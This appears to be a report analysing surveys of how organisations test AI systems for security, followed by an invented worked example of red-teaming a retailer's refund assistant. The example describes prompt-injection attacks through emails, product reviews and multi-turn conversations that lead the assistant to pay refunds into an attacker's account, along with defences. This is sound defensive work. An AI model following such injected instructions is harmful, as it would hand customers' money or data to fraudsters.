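| Protection built into the software | 6% |
| AI-based detection of attacks | 5% |
| A data-protection risk assessment | 5% |
| Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate of basic security | 3% |
| Cyber insurance | 2% |
| Staff training | 2% |
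| Don't know | 29% |

None of the listed answers describes a test of an AI system. An external provider may have run some tests, and a few firms may have tested without mentioning it. But the most common reply was that the respondent didn't know what the practices were or would be. A yes to DSIT's question is therefore very weak evidence that anyone has tested the system by attacking it.

Multiplying the two main percentages from the later survey gives the share of all UK businesses that have practices of this kind:

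0.31 × 0.24 ≈ 0.07

That is about 7%, or roughly 100,000 businesses. The share that test their AI systems is probably no higher, because a business that runs such tests would presumably say it had a practice in place. It may be much lower.

Quoted alone, though, the 7% figure makes British businesses seem more careless than they are, because about 69% neither use AI nor are actively considering it, and so weren't asked the question. Of all businesses, about 7% have practices for AI, 12% may introduce some within a year, 10% have no plans to, and 2% apparently don't know.

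The 24% figure has a similar but smaller problem. Of every 100 businesses, 31 got the question, but 6 of those are only considering AI and have little reason to write rules for a tool they haven't chosen. If none of those 6 had any practices, the rate among the other 25 would be about 30%. The margin of error for a group of this size is around four percentage points either way.

Testing may not be the most useful thing to ask many of these businesses about. In 2024, 38% of AI users named ChatGPT, more than any other product, and buying a ready-made system was the most common way to adopt every type of AI. A small firm can't do much to test ChatGPT itself, but it can limit what staff type into it and check what the supplier has done. Only 15% of UK businesses formally review the cyber risks from their immediate suppliers, though 48% of large ones do. When DSIT asked about buying new software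 of any kind, 38% said that security wasn't a major concern because they bought from established companies.

Relying on the supplier's testing is reasonable for the model, but much less so for what a business builds around it, such as a retailer's payment code, which the supplier can't test.

HackerOne and Kiteworks asked more directly about testing. HackerOne reported the share of systems tested, but not how much effort went into the testing. Kiteworks asked about red teaming, a term people use loosely in AI, though it suggests more demanding testing. It would be more informative to ask when somebody last tried to make a particular AI system do something harmful, how many attempts they made, and what changed as a result.

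### HackerOne's gap

HackerOne found that 89% of organisations in what it calls the "AI Security Gap" reported an AI-related attack or vulnerability in the past year. IT Brief New Zealand's *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* (2026) instead reports that 89% of organisations lack comprehensive testing for their AI systems. HackerOne's press release doesn't support that claim, which would also be hard to reconcile with the two-thirds of organisations that formally test most of their AI systems.

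HackerOne's *The Expanding AI Attack Surface*, which presents the full research, defines an organisation in the gap as one that tests 60% or less of its AI systems. About 34% of respondents fall into that group and so lack broad testing, while the other 66% test at least 61% of their systems. The press release's headline is easy to misread because it describes the organisations in the gap as lacking testing, although the group would include one that tests six of its ten AI systems.

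The press release also describes the gap as 28 points. HackerOne seems to have subtracted the 66% from 94%, the share of organisations that run more AI systems than a year ago. The two percentages measure different things. If no organisation had added AI systems, the same subtraction would give minus 66 points, even if the amount of testing stayed the same.

The 28% figure happens to be the lowest possible share of organisations that both added AI systems and test 60% or less of them. Even if every organisation that tests more than 60% had also added systems, another 28% of organisations would have added systems while testing 60% or less. The share can't be higher than 34%, because only 34% of organisations test 60% or less. HackerOne could have found the exact share by counting the organisations that did both.

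The comparison of risk is less dramatic than the 89% suggests. Across all respondents, 84% reported an attack or vulnerability. The rate for those outside the gap must therefore be about 81%:

(84 − 0.34 × 89) / 0.66 ≈ 81

With roughly 100 organisations in the gap and 200 outside it, an eight-point difference is just small enough to be due to chance. HackerOne also reports that organisations testing at least 91% of their AI systems were 16% less likely to have had an attack or vulnerability than those testing fewer. The difference may reflect better management in general, as with Cobalt's finding about continuous testing.

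Counting vulnerabilities together with attacks makes the results harder to interpret. An organisation that starts testing may well report more vulnerabilities, even as it becomes safer. Combining the two may also explain why HackerOne's 84% is so far above the 19% of Cobalt's respondents who reported a security incident involving AI.

### The sample behind the education figure

THE Journal reports that 6% of education organisations have carried out AI red teaming, although its headline states that only 6% of student-facing systems are tested. Either share could be much higher than the other, because a university might red-team one of its 20 AI systems and leave the rest untested, or test all 20 by another method.

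The survey probably included very few education organisations. Kiteworks had 225 respondents in ten industries, an average of about 22 in each. THE Journal gives other percentages for education: 84% can't detect unusual behaviour by AI, 79% can't restrict AI agents to their authorised purpose, 74% don't isolate AI on the network, and 68% have no emergency off switch. When rounded, these percentages match 16, 15, 14 and 13 respondents out of 19.

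In a group of that size, 6% would be a single respondent. One out of 19 rounds to 5%, but one out of 18 rounds to 6%, so somebody may have skipped the question. Larger groups would also fit the percentages, such as 62 respondents of whom four had red-teamed, but then one of the ten industries would make up more than a quarter of the whole sample.

If the result really is one out of 18, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 27%. It is still unlikely that most education organisations red-team their AI, but this percentage can't show that education does worse than other industries. A second organisation answering yes would have nearly doubled the figure.

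### How much of the lag is peculiar to AI

Businesses that don't test their AI may not test their other systems either. DSIT asked all 2,112 businesses what they had done in the past 12 months to identify cyber risks of any kind. In its 2024 survey, it asked the same question of 350 businesses that were using AI or planning to.

| Step taken in the past 12 months | All UK businesses, 2025/2026 | Businesses using or planning to use AI, 2024 |
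|---|---|---|
| At least one of the steps below | 52% | 78% |
| Security monitoring tools | 32% | 55% |
| Risk assessment covering cyber security | 30% | 59% |
| Testing staff, for example with mock phishing emails | 22% | 40% |
| Vulnerability audit | 18% | 48% |
| Penetration test | 13% | 33% |
| Threat intelligence | 11% | 24% |

Only 30% of UK businesses had carried out any risk assessment that covered cyber security, which makes the 24% with practices for AI much less surprising. Only 13% had commissioned or run a penetration test of any kind in the past year, so at most 13% could have had their AI penetration-tested. Surveys that cover only AI don't show this, and a reader may conclude that businesses test their software well and neglect AI in particular.

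But 30% is too low a baseline for businesses that use AI, because they take more care over security in general. In the 2024 survey, 59% of businesses that use AI had carried out a cyber risk assessment, about twice the rate for all businesses.

Business size explains some of the difference. Risk assessments are more common in medium (62%) and large businesses (72%) than in small ones (41%), and the overall rate of 30% implies a rate of about 27% for micro businesses. At these rates, a sample with the same mix of sizes as the 2024 survey would have an overall rate of about 43%. The remaining 16 percentage points may come from the choice of sectors, which included finance and information technology. They may also come from who agreed to take part, since only 3% of the businesses that interviewers called completed the survey, and those interested in security may have been more willing.

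The fairest comparison is within this group, where about 59% of businesses had assessed their cyber risks and 40% of those already using AI had at least one practice specific to it. If the 59% also holds for the AI users, at least 19 in every 100 of them had assessed their ordinary cyber risks but couldn't confirm having a practice for AI. Another 41 in every 100 had no recent cyber risk assessment or didn't know of one.

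The general weakness is therefore the larger part of the problem, but AI adds to it. The 19 might include businesses that looked at their AI use and reasonably decided it needed no special treatment, and the surveys of businesses' reasons give some idea of how common that is. The general weakness also affects what might help, because a business that has never assessed any cyber risk is unlikely to start by testing its chatbot with repeated injection attacks.

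### Whether the gap is closing

The World Economic Forum's figures are the most encouraging. The share of organisations with a process for assessing AI tools rose from 37% to 64% in a year. Even with only 200 respondents each year, chance would rarely produce a change of more than ten points. A different mix of respondents could produce a larger change, but most of the rise is probably real. Many large organisations seem to have added a security check to how they approve new AI tools.

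In 24% of organisations, the security assessment happens only once. This is a poor fit for AI products because suppliers keep replacing the models inside them. If a retailer's supplier updates its model in March, an assessment from January describes a system that customers no longer use. About a third of organisations still have no assessment process at all.

The two British surveys, which found 40% in 2024 and 24% in 2025, covered different groups of businesses, so they do not show a fall. The first covered only current users of AI in selected sectors, with extra medium and large businesses. The second covered all sectors and included businesses that were only considering AI. The 31% of micro businesses in 2024 is a closer comparison, because micro businesses dominate the later figure. Without the businesses only considering AI, the later figure could be as high as 30%, so the results are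 compatible with no change.

Ordinary security work does not seem to be improving rapidly either. The share of UK businesses that assess their cyber risks rose from 29% in the previous survey to 30%, but among small businesses it fell from 48% to 41%. Use of penetration testing rose from 11% in the 2023 survey to 13%.

One hopeful figure in DSIT's summary is that 38% of the businesses using or considering AI are planning to introduce practices for it within a year. But according to DSIT's questionnaire, the answer those businesses chose was that they "may implement these in the next 12 months". That answer doesn't commit them to anything, and it is easy to give to an interviewer who has just pointed out an omission.

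None of these surveys shows a trend in actual testing. HackerOne's 66% is for a single year. Cobalt found that security staff feel less able to keep up with AI than they did a year earlier. This suggests the opposite trend to the World Economic Forum's figures, but confidence can fall because people have learned more about the problem.

The number of untested systems can grow even when the rate of testing rises. Suppose a company has 10 AI systems and tests 7 of them. A year later it has 20 and tests 15. Its coverage has risen from 70% to 75%, but the number of untested systems has grown from 3 to 5. In HackerOne's survey, 94% of respondents were running more AI systems than a year earlier, so many organisations could be in this position.

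## Evidence on why organisations have been slow to change

Researchers and survey companies have proposed six main explanations for why so few organisations test their AI systems thoroughly. Organisations may believe that their existing controls are enough, or that an attack is unlikely. They may lack people with the right skills. It may be unclear who is responsible for the problem, while managers push for a release. The model may belong to a supplier, so the customer cannot inspect or repair it. Testing methods may also be too unsettled for organisations to buy them with confidence.

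Nearly all the evidence consists of opinions from people who were asked why they or their customers have done so little to adapt, and people don't always know the real reason or admit it. None of these studies isolates a cause. That would require comparing similar companies of which only some had, say, hired a specialist. Without such a comparison, one can still check an explanation by looking for other things that should be true if it is right.

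### The first studies of practitioners

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who at some smaller organisations were the same person. All 28 organisations called AI security important, but only 6 were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

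Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28, apparently because it includes three government bodies that hadn't given a satisfactory answer. Both figures are a large majority of a group that should have been ahead of other organisations, since ten of its members worked in cyber security.

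Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 staff. They asked each person to draw their machine-learning system and mark where an attacker could strike. Five didn't mention attacks on the model until the interviewers raised the subject. Others confused these attacks with ordinary break-ins. One participant thought a data poisoner would first have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, although an ordinary user might be able to upload the harmful data. The researchers also approached two multinationals, but both refused after an internal risk assessment.

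*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) followed this with a questionnaire of 139 practitioners. About half rated the chance of an attack on their AI in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17% rated it as high or very high. Nine people declined to take part because they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant to them, so the sample probably overstates how much practitioners knew.

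### What has changed since

These studies dealt mostly with poisoning, altered inputs and stolen models, because few companies had yet connected a language model to anything important. In December 2025, Pentera (2026) surveyed 300 security executives at US companies with at least 3,000 staff. Pentera sells automated security testing, so it gains if companies conclude they test too little.

Pentera asked executives to name the two biggest barriers to securing AI. Half named a lack of expertise, and 48% named poor visibility of where their company uses AI. Fewer chose a lack of dedicated tools (36%), unclear testing methods (30%) or a limited budget (17%). At most 12% said AI security wasn't their top priority.

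The dismissive attitude of 2020 seems to have faded, but organisations still lack the know-how. The comparison is loose, though, because Kumar and colleagues also interviewed people at small businesses and non-profits. A security executive may also find it easier to blame a skills shortage than to admit that AI security isn't a priority.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. The interviewees mostly worked on harmful content rather than security. The interviews still fill a gap because they cover what happens to the results when an organisation does test, while earlier studies mostly examined why organisations did nothing.

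### The British companies that sell the tests

DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) covers companies that sell security services. Between November 2025 and January 2026, a research firm working for DSIT surveyed 200 providers of software security services and 50 providers of AI security services. The 50 were almost half of the AI security providers that DSIT knew of in Britain.

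| | Software security | AI security |
|---|---|---|
| Providers identified in 2025 | 960 | 66 |
| Providers identified in 2026 | 1,141 | 111 |
| Providers surveyed | 200 | 50 |
| Average client interest, by type of service (1 to 10) | 5.8 to 6.2 | 6.2 to 7.2 |
| Aware of the government's code of practice for their field | 81% | 92% |
| Aware of the global standard for AI security | Not asked | 86% |
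| Would offer more if client demand rose substantially | 33% | About 70% |
| Would offer more if there were legislation | 55% | 51% |
| Services costing a client at least £50,000 a year | 7% | 37% |

The AI security market is about a tenth the size of the software security market. It appears to have grown by 68% in a year, though some of that growth may come from a more thorough search. The boundaries of the software security market are also uncertain. An earlier desk study found only 108 specialist providers in the country, yet 141 of the 200 respondents in this survey called themselves specialists.

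The providers rated clients' interest in AI security slightly higher than their interest in software security. But they were rating only clients and potential clients they had dealt with, which leaves out businesses that have never thought about testing their chatbots and so haven't contacted a testing company.

Providers who scored interest at 5 or below explained why it was low. For AI, they usually said that clients didn't prioritise security, underestimated the likelihood or impact of a breach, or thought their existing measures were enough. Some added that clients were poorly informed about the threats. These providers were a small part of an already small sample, and DSIT advises caution. Providers also have a commercial reason to think that a client who declines their services has misjudged the risk.

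Where interest was high, providers mostly attributed it to fear of data breaches, disruption or attacks through suppliers. Over half also mentioned regulation, and just under half mentioned contracts. When DSIT asked what would lead providers to offer more, about 70% of AI providers said more demand, but DSIT didn't directly ask what would raise demand. A few providers suggested that buyers could require the code of practice in procurement, or that insurers could insist on certain measures. In the United States, 44% of the executives in Pentera's survey said their cyber insurer already required proof of penetration testing on their AI.

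Awareness of the official documents is high among AI providers, but 48% claimed detailed knowledge of the code and only 16% said they referred to it when dealing with clients. They rated its likely influence on their work at 6.1 out of 10. A lack of published guidance is therefore unlikely to be holding providers back, though their customers may never have heard of the guidance.

DSIT concludes from the wide range of prices that cost is unlikely to be much of a barrier for smaller organisations. That seems too optimistic. Providers reported that 35% of AI security services are free to the client, but it isn't clear what those services include, and few small firms could afford the 37% that cost £50,000 or more. Budget ranked low among the barriers in Pentera's survey, but the companies surveyed spend an average of about $300,000 a year on penetration testing.

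### Confidence in existing controls

Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 people, nine of whom believed they already had some defence against attacks on their models. Some of them were partly right, because having a person check the training data makes poisoning harder. But three of the five people who mentioned human checks of this kind hadn't introduced them for security.

Pentera found that 75% of companies protect their AI with tools made for other purposes, such as securing laptops or cloud services. The companies may not consider these tools adequate, since only 1% of executives said they were very confident of defending their AI. Another 78% were somewhat confident but admitted to gaps, and 44% said that security for AI lagged behind the rest of their systems. Most were already looking at tools made for AI.

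Executives at large American companies seem to use the old tools while doubting that those tools are enough. False confidence may be more common at smaller companies, but the evidence for that is a handful of interviews and the impressions of people selling an alternative.

### Low expectations of attack

Seven of the 15 people in Bieringer and colleagues' study doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability to attack their models. One, who worked in healthcare, couldn't see what anybody would gain by fooling the company's model. In Grosse and colleagues' questionnaire, the most common reason respondents gave for dismissing data poisoning was that no outsider could reach the training data, which is often a sound argument.

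Grosse and colleagues found that people who expected an attack reported more safeguards than those who did not, as did people whose systems somebody had already circumvented. Chance alone would produce a link as strong as either of these only about 1% of the time. Organisation size had no detectable effect on the number of safeguards, which counts against the idea that small companies do less simply because they have fewer staff.

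This is the best evidence for any of the six explanations, because it connects a belief with reported behaviour. But the safeguards included documentation and emergency plans, so the result isn't specifically about testing. The influence could also run the other way, since a company that monitors its models will notice more attacks and then expect more of them.

### Shortage of skills

Half of the executives Pentera surveyed named a lack of expertise as a barrier, more than named any other. The people who build models often know little about attacking them. In Grosse and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 82% said they knew about machine learning and 35% about security, but only 17% said they knew about machine learning, security and attacks on models.

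Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed only 12 people for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Those with a background in security worried more about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no detectable difference. But ten of the 12 had worked with machine learning, which left only two people to compare them with.

A shortage of skills should lead companies to hire more staff and make outside help hard to find. Pentera reports that 35% of companies expected to add staff for AI security in 2026, while 64% planned to spend more without adding any. In Britain, about 70% of AI security providers wanted more clients, which is hard to reconcile with many companies being unable to find testers.

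Both observations fit a narrower version of the explanation, in which a company lacks the one or two people who would know that it needs a test and what to ask for. The wider shortage could still develop later. Based on DSIT's survey of businesses, roughly 350,000 British businesses have adopted AI or are adopting it. If 1% of them asked for a test in the same year, the 111 providers would gain an average of about 32 new clients each.

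### Ownership and pressure to release

In 56% of the companies Pentera surveyed, several teams share responsibility for the security of AI, while only 1% said that nobody was responsible. Sharing responsibility makes it easier for each team to assume that another is dealing with the problem, even if it isn't the same as confusion. One of Bieringer and colleagues' interviewees, for example, called it a concern for other teams. A 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and risk managers, found that 56% of respondents didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, though some may not have needed to know for their jobs.

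If ownership matters, companies where one team is responsible for testing should test more than those where several teams share it. Pentera asked the same 300 companies about both ownership and what their penetration testers target, so the comparison would be simple to make.

MSP Channel's *Assessing AI deployment risks and security challenges* reports that 67% of the 3,700 business and IT decision-makers surveyed by TrendAI had felt pressure to approve AI projects despite security concerns. One in seven called those concerns "extreme" but went ahead. The 67% is the most often quoted figure on pressure, but TrendAI sells security software and so benefits from a picture of companies rushing ahead unprotected. The figure may also include people who resisted the pressure, and the survey can't show whether the others would have tested more with more time.

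The interviews by Ren, Cheon and Li show how pressure can affect testing. Eleven participants described testing that began only after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and a delay. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the defenders ought to win because this would avoid trouble later.

In another project, testers broke into an AI weather-prediction system and paused the sensors connected to it. At first, the managers enjoyed the testers' invented disaster warnings and thought of using them on social media. Once they understood what the break-in meant, they ordered the testers to stop. The defenders could not fix the weakness, which was part of the system's design.

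The testers also tended to be junior and outnumbered. One government project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, reasoning that regulators would go after the worst.

None of these people described bad results holding up a product without much argument, as some should have if release pressure had little influence on testing. The closest case involved an app for trying on make-up and clothes, whose early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements. Those results also caused friction with the product's managers, but Apple's rules presumably made them harder to ignore.

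These accounts come from a small group with an average age of 26, many of whom joined the study through other participants. They establish that managers sometimes suppress or soften test results, but they can't show how often.

### Dependence on suppliers

Ten of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues studied used machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Many security analysts similarly assumed that free toolkits from companies such as Google and Facebook had already been tested against attacks on models. When asked which attack would hurt them most, four organisations chose a backdoored model, which a malicious supplier could provide, and none chose a provider recovering its customers' training data.

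But dependence on suppliers can't have been the main problem in 2020. Only ten organisations rented their models, so at least 12 of the 22 that lacked protection must have built their own. Those organisations could have inspected and retrained their models, but they hadn't secured them.

The explanation has probably become stronger since then, because most companies now rent a language model they can't retrain. Cobalt's chief technology officer gives this as a major reason why customers fix so few serious findings in AI applications. But it better explains why companies don't repair the model than why they don't test the system. A retailer owns its refund assistant's permissions and payment code, and can test and change both without the supplier's permission. If dependence on suppliers were the real obstacle, companies would test those parts thoroughly and leave only the model untested. None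 of these studies collected separate data on each part.

### Unsettled methods

Researchers and service providers agree that there is no settled way to test an AI system. Majumdar and colleagues report that there is no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red teaming, and that red teaming may sometimes be more of a performance than a way to reduce risk. Most of the secure development services that British providers described were forms of penetration testing, supplemented by methods that individual firms had devised. DSIT found even less agreement about how to secure an AI system once it is in use. Eleven of the testers in China had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available.

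Without agreed methods, two quotations for an "AI penetration test" may describe different work, and a clean report from one firm may be worth much less than one from another. Agreed methods would let buyers compare offers and would probably narrow the range of prices, which now runs from nothing to over £50,000.

But uncertainty about methods doesn't seem to stop companies that want to test. Only 30% of the executives Pentera surveyed listed it among their two main barriers, and 52% said they already had penetration testers test their AI systems. The uncertainty seems more likely to lower the quality of the tests.

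### The case for waiting

All six explanations treat the delay as a failing, but for some organisations it may be a sensible decision.

There are few documented losses. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 17% of the 139 respondents said someone had got around their AI systems, but only five described a clear attack on machine learning. Two of those five cases involved self-driving cars that misread images, and the respondents doubted that this was deliberate. More recently, EchoLeak and ShadowLeak exposed serious flaws in widely used products, but neither case produced evidence of an attack on real customers.

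The stakes are also often low. A two-person firm that drafts letters with ChatGPT does not let the model take actions itself, and its staff read the letters before sending them.

Even for an AI system with real powers, a test can cost more than it saves. If 0.2% of hostile emails obtain a false refund of £400, the retailer's expected loss from 50 such emails a year is £40:

50 × 0.002 × £400 = £40

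With 50,000 hostile emails a year it would be £40,000, still less than the price of many AI security services. The money might not buy a repair, because prompt injection, the most common finding, has no complete fix. A supplier may also replace the model a few months later, which would make the results out of date. A company that waits two years may get a better model and a better test, perhaps for less money.

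### Where the case for waiting breaks down

The retailer's calculation depends on the 0.2%, which it can't know without testing its own system. When government testers wrote new attacks for one model, the success rate rose from 11% to 81%. At 81%, the same 50 emails would cost the retailer £16,200 a year, and a criminal who found an email that worked would probably send more than 50. The loss would go beyond refunds if the assistant could also send out customers' data, which the retailer could check cheaply with ordinary tests.

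The shortage of documented losses is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many companies wouldn't recognise an attack on their AI. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, nine of the people who reported a circumvention described it too vaguely to classify. A cyber security worker interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues had seen plenty of criminals exploit gaps in AI for partly automated fraud, probably without knowing that the technique had a name. In Pentera's survey, 18% of the companies that reported a break-in (about 40 companies) said their AI systems were among those compromised, though the attackers may have got in by conventional means.

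A company can act on a security finding even when nobody can fix the flaw in the model. The retailer could require approval for every refund, choose a more resistant model, or keep the assistant from handling money.

Kumar and colleagues recall that in 2001 the Code Red worm spread through Microsoft's web server software because of an error in a single line of code. In January 2002 Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix its known security bugs. The development process that grew out of this included routine security checks, and reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and its successor, Vista. These figures come from a Microsoft team, and other things also changed over those years. But the episode fits the finding that organisations add safeguards after they have been attacked, and it suggests how much security work can build up before then.

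Waiting is therefore reasonable for the firm that uses AI to draft letters, but not for most agents that can move money or read private data. A company that still waits with such an agent needs to be able to notice an attack and switch the agent off. In ISACA's poll, only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down an AI system and tested it regularly.

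## How AI security tests should be run, and by whom

The retailer's refund assistant can pay out money and read customers' orders, so it would be unwise to delay testing it. A full test starts with a plan and ends with a retest after the repairs. The retailer and all its test results below are invented, but the results are realistic in size.

### Planning the test

Majumdar and colleagues would start by asking, before anyone builds the system, whether the job needs AI at all. They also advise the system's owners to write down what it must never do. The retailer might decide that the assistant must never pay a refund into a stranger's account, show one customer's details to another, or email people who haven't written to the shop.

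The testers then list who might want to cause these events and what each attacker can do. A dishonest customer can send a few emails and read the replies. A fraud ring can open hundreds of accounts and share any wording that works. Someone who posts a product review can add text to the model's input without contacting the shop.

Sinha and colleagues recommend basing these profiles on reports of real attacks and on the system's logs. They repeat the criticism that jailbreak research often ignores easier ways to get the same material, such as a web search. The retailer's testers would make a similar mistake if they spent a week extracting a returns policy that anyone can read on the website.

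The choice of tools also limits what testers can find. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires people to test its security. Lockpicks help the testers get into the building, but carrying them may make employees suspicious if the testers try to talk their way in. If the tools don't match the bank's priorities, the test can give it a false sense of security. Similarly, a retailer that gives its testers only a chat window prevents them from testing attacks through product reviews.

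Before the test, both sides agree on rules of engagement. Sinha and colleagues expect the host organisation to set the scope and goals, give testers legal protection, and let them publish the results after a grace period. The testers have to stay within the agreed limits and report their findings responsibly. The retailer should also name someone who can stop the test at any hour.

### Testing the ordinary software

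Cyber red teams use standard tools to find easy flaws before attempting anything complicated, because attackers do the same. The retailer's testers therefore scan the software around the model for outdated components and try the usual attacks on the web pages and the database.

Next, the testers bypass the model and send requests straight to the payment code, as a hijacked model might. They ask it to refund order 1047 twice, to refund more than the customer paid, and to send the money to a different bank account. The code rejects the first two requests but accepts the third, because its developers assumed that only the assistant would call it and would always supply the right account. This is the most serious flaw in the system, and the testers have found it before sending any hostile emails. They leave it in the test copy for now, to see whether an email can exploit it.

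### Writing goals that a program can check

A good goal for a security test is an event that would appear in the system's records. People will disagree about whether an attack achieved a vaguer goal, such as "make the assistant misbehave".

| Goal | How testers check it |
|---|---|
| Pay a refund to the wrong account | The payment record shows a different account from the one that paid for the order |
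| Pay more than £50 without approval | The payment record has no matching approval |
| Disclose another customer's address | An invented address, planted in the test database, appears in an outgoing email or web request |
| Email an outsider | The mail log shows a recipient who never wrote to the shop |
| Reveal the refund rules | A second model compares the reply with the rules, and people check a sample of its verdicts |

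Without such records, even specialists find it hard to decide whether an attack worked. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of hostile prompts for language models. Some described replies that began with a refusal but then gave the harmful answer. Others didn't know how to count a reply that complied with a dangerous request but gave useless instructions.

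These interviews are a better guide to academic research than to commercial security testing. Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry. The recruiters also left out projects about security exploits, so most of the discussion was about harmful content.

### Attacking through every input

An attacker can put text in several parts of an email, including the subject line, the body, an attachment and the quoted messages. The customer's account name and delivery notes, product reviews and a courier's tracking messages may also reach the model. The testers make a grid of goals and inputs and attack each combination that makes sense.

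They should also try attacks that develop over several emails. A fraudster might ask an innocent question about an order, mention a new bank account in the next email, and later ask for a refund to "the account we discussed". The last email might fail on its own but succeed as part of the conversation. Only three of the 22 interviewees had worked on attacks over several turns. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn exchange in English.

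Ten interviewees reused existing collections of attacks, which makes results easier to compare but also means adopting someone else's definition of harm. A public list of jailbreaks, for example, probably contains nothing about refunds. Collections can also be less varied than their length suggests. One interviewee found that most of the over 100 harmful actions in a well-known collection were rewordings of one another.

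Automated tools can have similar limits. Lempinen and colleagues report that garak, a free scanner for language models, relies heavily on static attack data. The retailer's testers can start with such a tool, but they have to revise their attacks after each failure, since adaptive attacks succeed far more often than static ones.

### Repeating attacks and reporting the uncertainty

The testers write 20 different emails, each designed to get the refund for order 1047 paid into their own account. They send each email 20 times. The assistant requests the payment in 92 of the 400 attempts, or 23%. Twelve of the emails never work, three work 4 times each, and five work 16 times each.

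For 400 independent attempts, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 27%. This is too narrow, because sending one email 20 times reveals little about how a different email would do. It is better to treat each email's success rate as a single observation. The 20 rates have a mean of 23% and a standard deviation of 34.5 percentage points, so the interval is roughly

23 ± 2.09 × 34.5 / √20 ≈ 7% to 39%

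where 2.09 is the standard multiplier for a sample of 20. Testers may have to do this calculation themselves, since Lempinen and colleagues cite a study which found that most frameworks for testing language models treat each run as an isolated event.

Even the wider interval understates the risk, because five of the emails work 80% of the time and a fraudster needs only one of them. The test report should therefore give the success rate for each email as well as the average.

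### Checking the automated judge

Scripts check most of the goals, but the testers use a second model to judge whether replies reveal the refund rules. They give it 1,000 replies to attacks with this goal, and it flags 60 as disclosures.

Two people then read all 60 flagged replies without knowing the judge's verdict, mixed with a random 200 of the 940 that it didn't flag. They confirm 36 of the flagged replies and find 2 disclosures among the 200 others. If the rest of the unflagged replies are similar, the judge missed about 9 in total:

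940 × 2 / 200 = 9.4

The best estimate is therefore about 45 disclosures, or 4.5%, instead of the judge's 6%. The estimate of missed cases comes from only two replies, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to about 30. Reading more of the unflagged replies would narrow that range.

Many researchers do less than this. Eight of the 22 interviewees said that people checked some of their results. Most of the 22 had no particular criteria for choosing these raters, and several used students or colleagues. The interviewees generally trusted human judgement more than a model's. But one had run a contest that produced more than 2 million chats, far too many for people to read. Another complained that researchers don't examine how good automated judges are, and wanted each judge strictly tested before anyone relies on it.

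### Rating severity by what the system may do

The severity of an injection depends on the assistant's permissions, and in the retailer's test copy the assistant can send any refund to any account.

The testers can estimate the worst plausible loss by multiplying. Suppose the assistant handles 300 emails overnight, when no staff are watching. If a fraud ring sends all 300, uses the wording that works 80% of the time and claims £400 on each order, it would take £96,000 before morning:

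300 × 0.8 × £400 = £96,000

The testers therefore rate the finding as critical. They would give the same rating if the success rate were 8%, because the ring could send more emails or take several nights. This makes the rating more stable than one based mainly on the attack success rate, which can change whenever someone finds better wording for the attack.

### Making repairs outside the model

The retailer can reword the assistant's instructions, but it can't rely on the model to follow them. Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they add the right controls. Each control makes the assistant less useful, though, so the retailer has to decide how much convenience to give up.

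The cheapest repair is to narrow the assistant's permissions. The developers change the payment code so that it sends refunds only to the account that paid for the order. An email that tricks the model can't redirect a refund, because the model no longer chooses the account. Staff now have to handle refunds for expired cards and returned gifts. The developers also limit automatic refunds to £100 per customer per month, which will occasionally delay refunds to an honest customer who has bought several faulty items.

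Another option is human approval. The retailer had let the assistant refund up to £50 by itself, but the limit appeared only in the assistant's instructions. It now requires staff to approve any refund over £20, and the payment code enforces this. Customers wait longer and staff have more work. Someone who approves hundreds of ordinary refunds a day will also probably stop reading them closely, which weakens the protection. The approval screen should show the order details straight from the database, because a hijacked model could write a convincing but false summary.

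The retailer could also separate untrusted text from the tools. In this design, one model reads the email but can't use any tools. It fills in a form with an order number, an amount and one of eight reasons for the claim. Ordinary code checks that the order belongs to the sender, then passes only the form to the part of the system that requests refunds. White text in the email could still make the model fill in the form wrongly, but it couldn't redirect the money, because the form has no field for a bank account.

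This design loses anything that doesn't fit on the form. The retailer tries it on 500 real emails from the past year and finds that 140 (28%) need a person to handle them, for example because the customer wants a replacement for one item and a refund for another. It decides against the form but removes product reviews from the documents that the assistant can search. The assistant can no longer tell customers whether other buyers have had the same problem, but the retailer thinks this is a small loss compared with the benefit of closing off one route of attack.

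### Retesting with the old attacks and new ones

After the repairs, the testers resend the original 20 emails, 20 times each. They also write 20 new emails aimed at the changed system and send those 20 times each.

| Invented results | Before repairs | After repairs, original emails | After repairs, new emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Assistant requested a refund to the wrong account | 92 (23%) | 12 (3%) | 68 (17%) |
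| 95% confidence interval | 7% to 39% | 0% to 7% | 4% to 30% |
| Money reached the wrong account | 92 times | Never | Never |

After the repairs, the model failed on 17% of the new emails, and the interval for that rate overlaps so much with the one from before the repairs that the new instructions may not have helped at all. If the testers had used only the original emails, the problem would have seemed almost fixed, because the failure rate on those fell from 23% to 3%.

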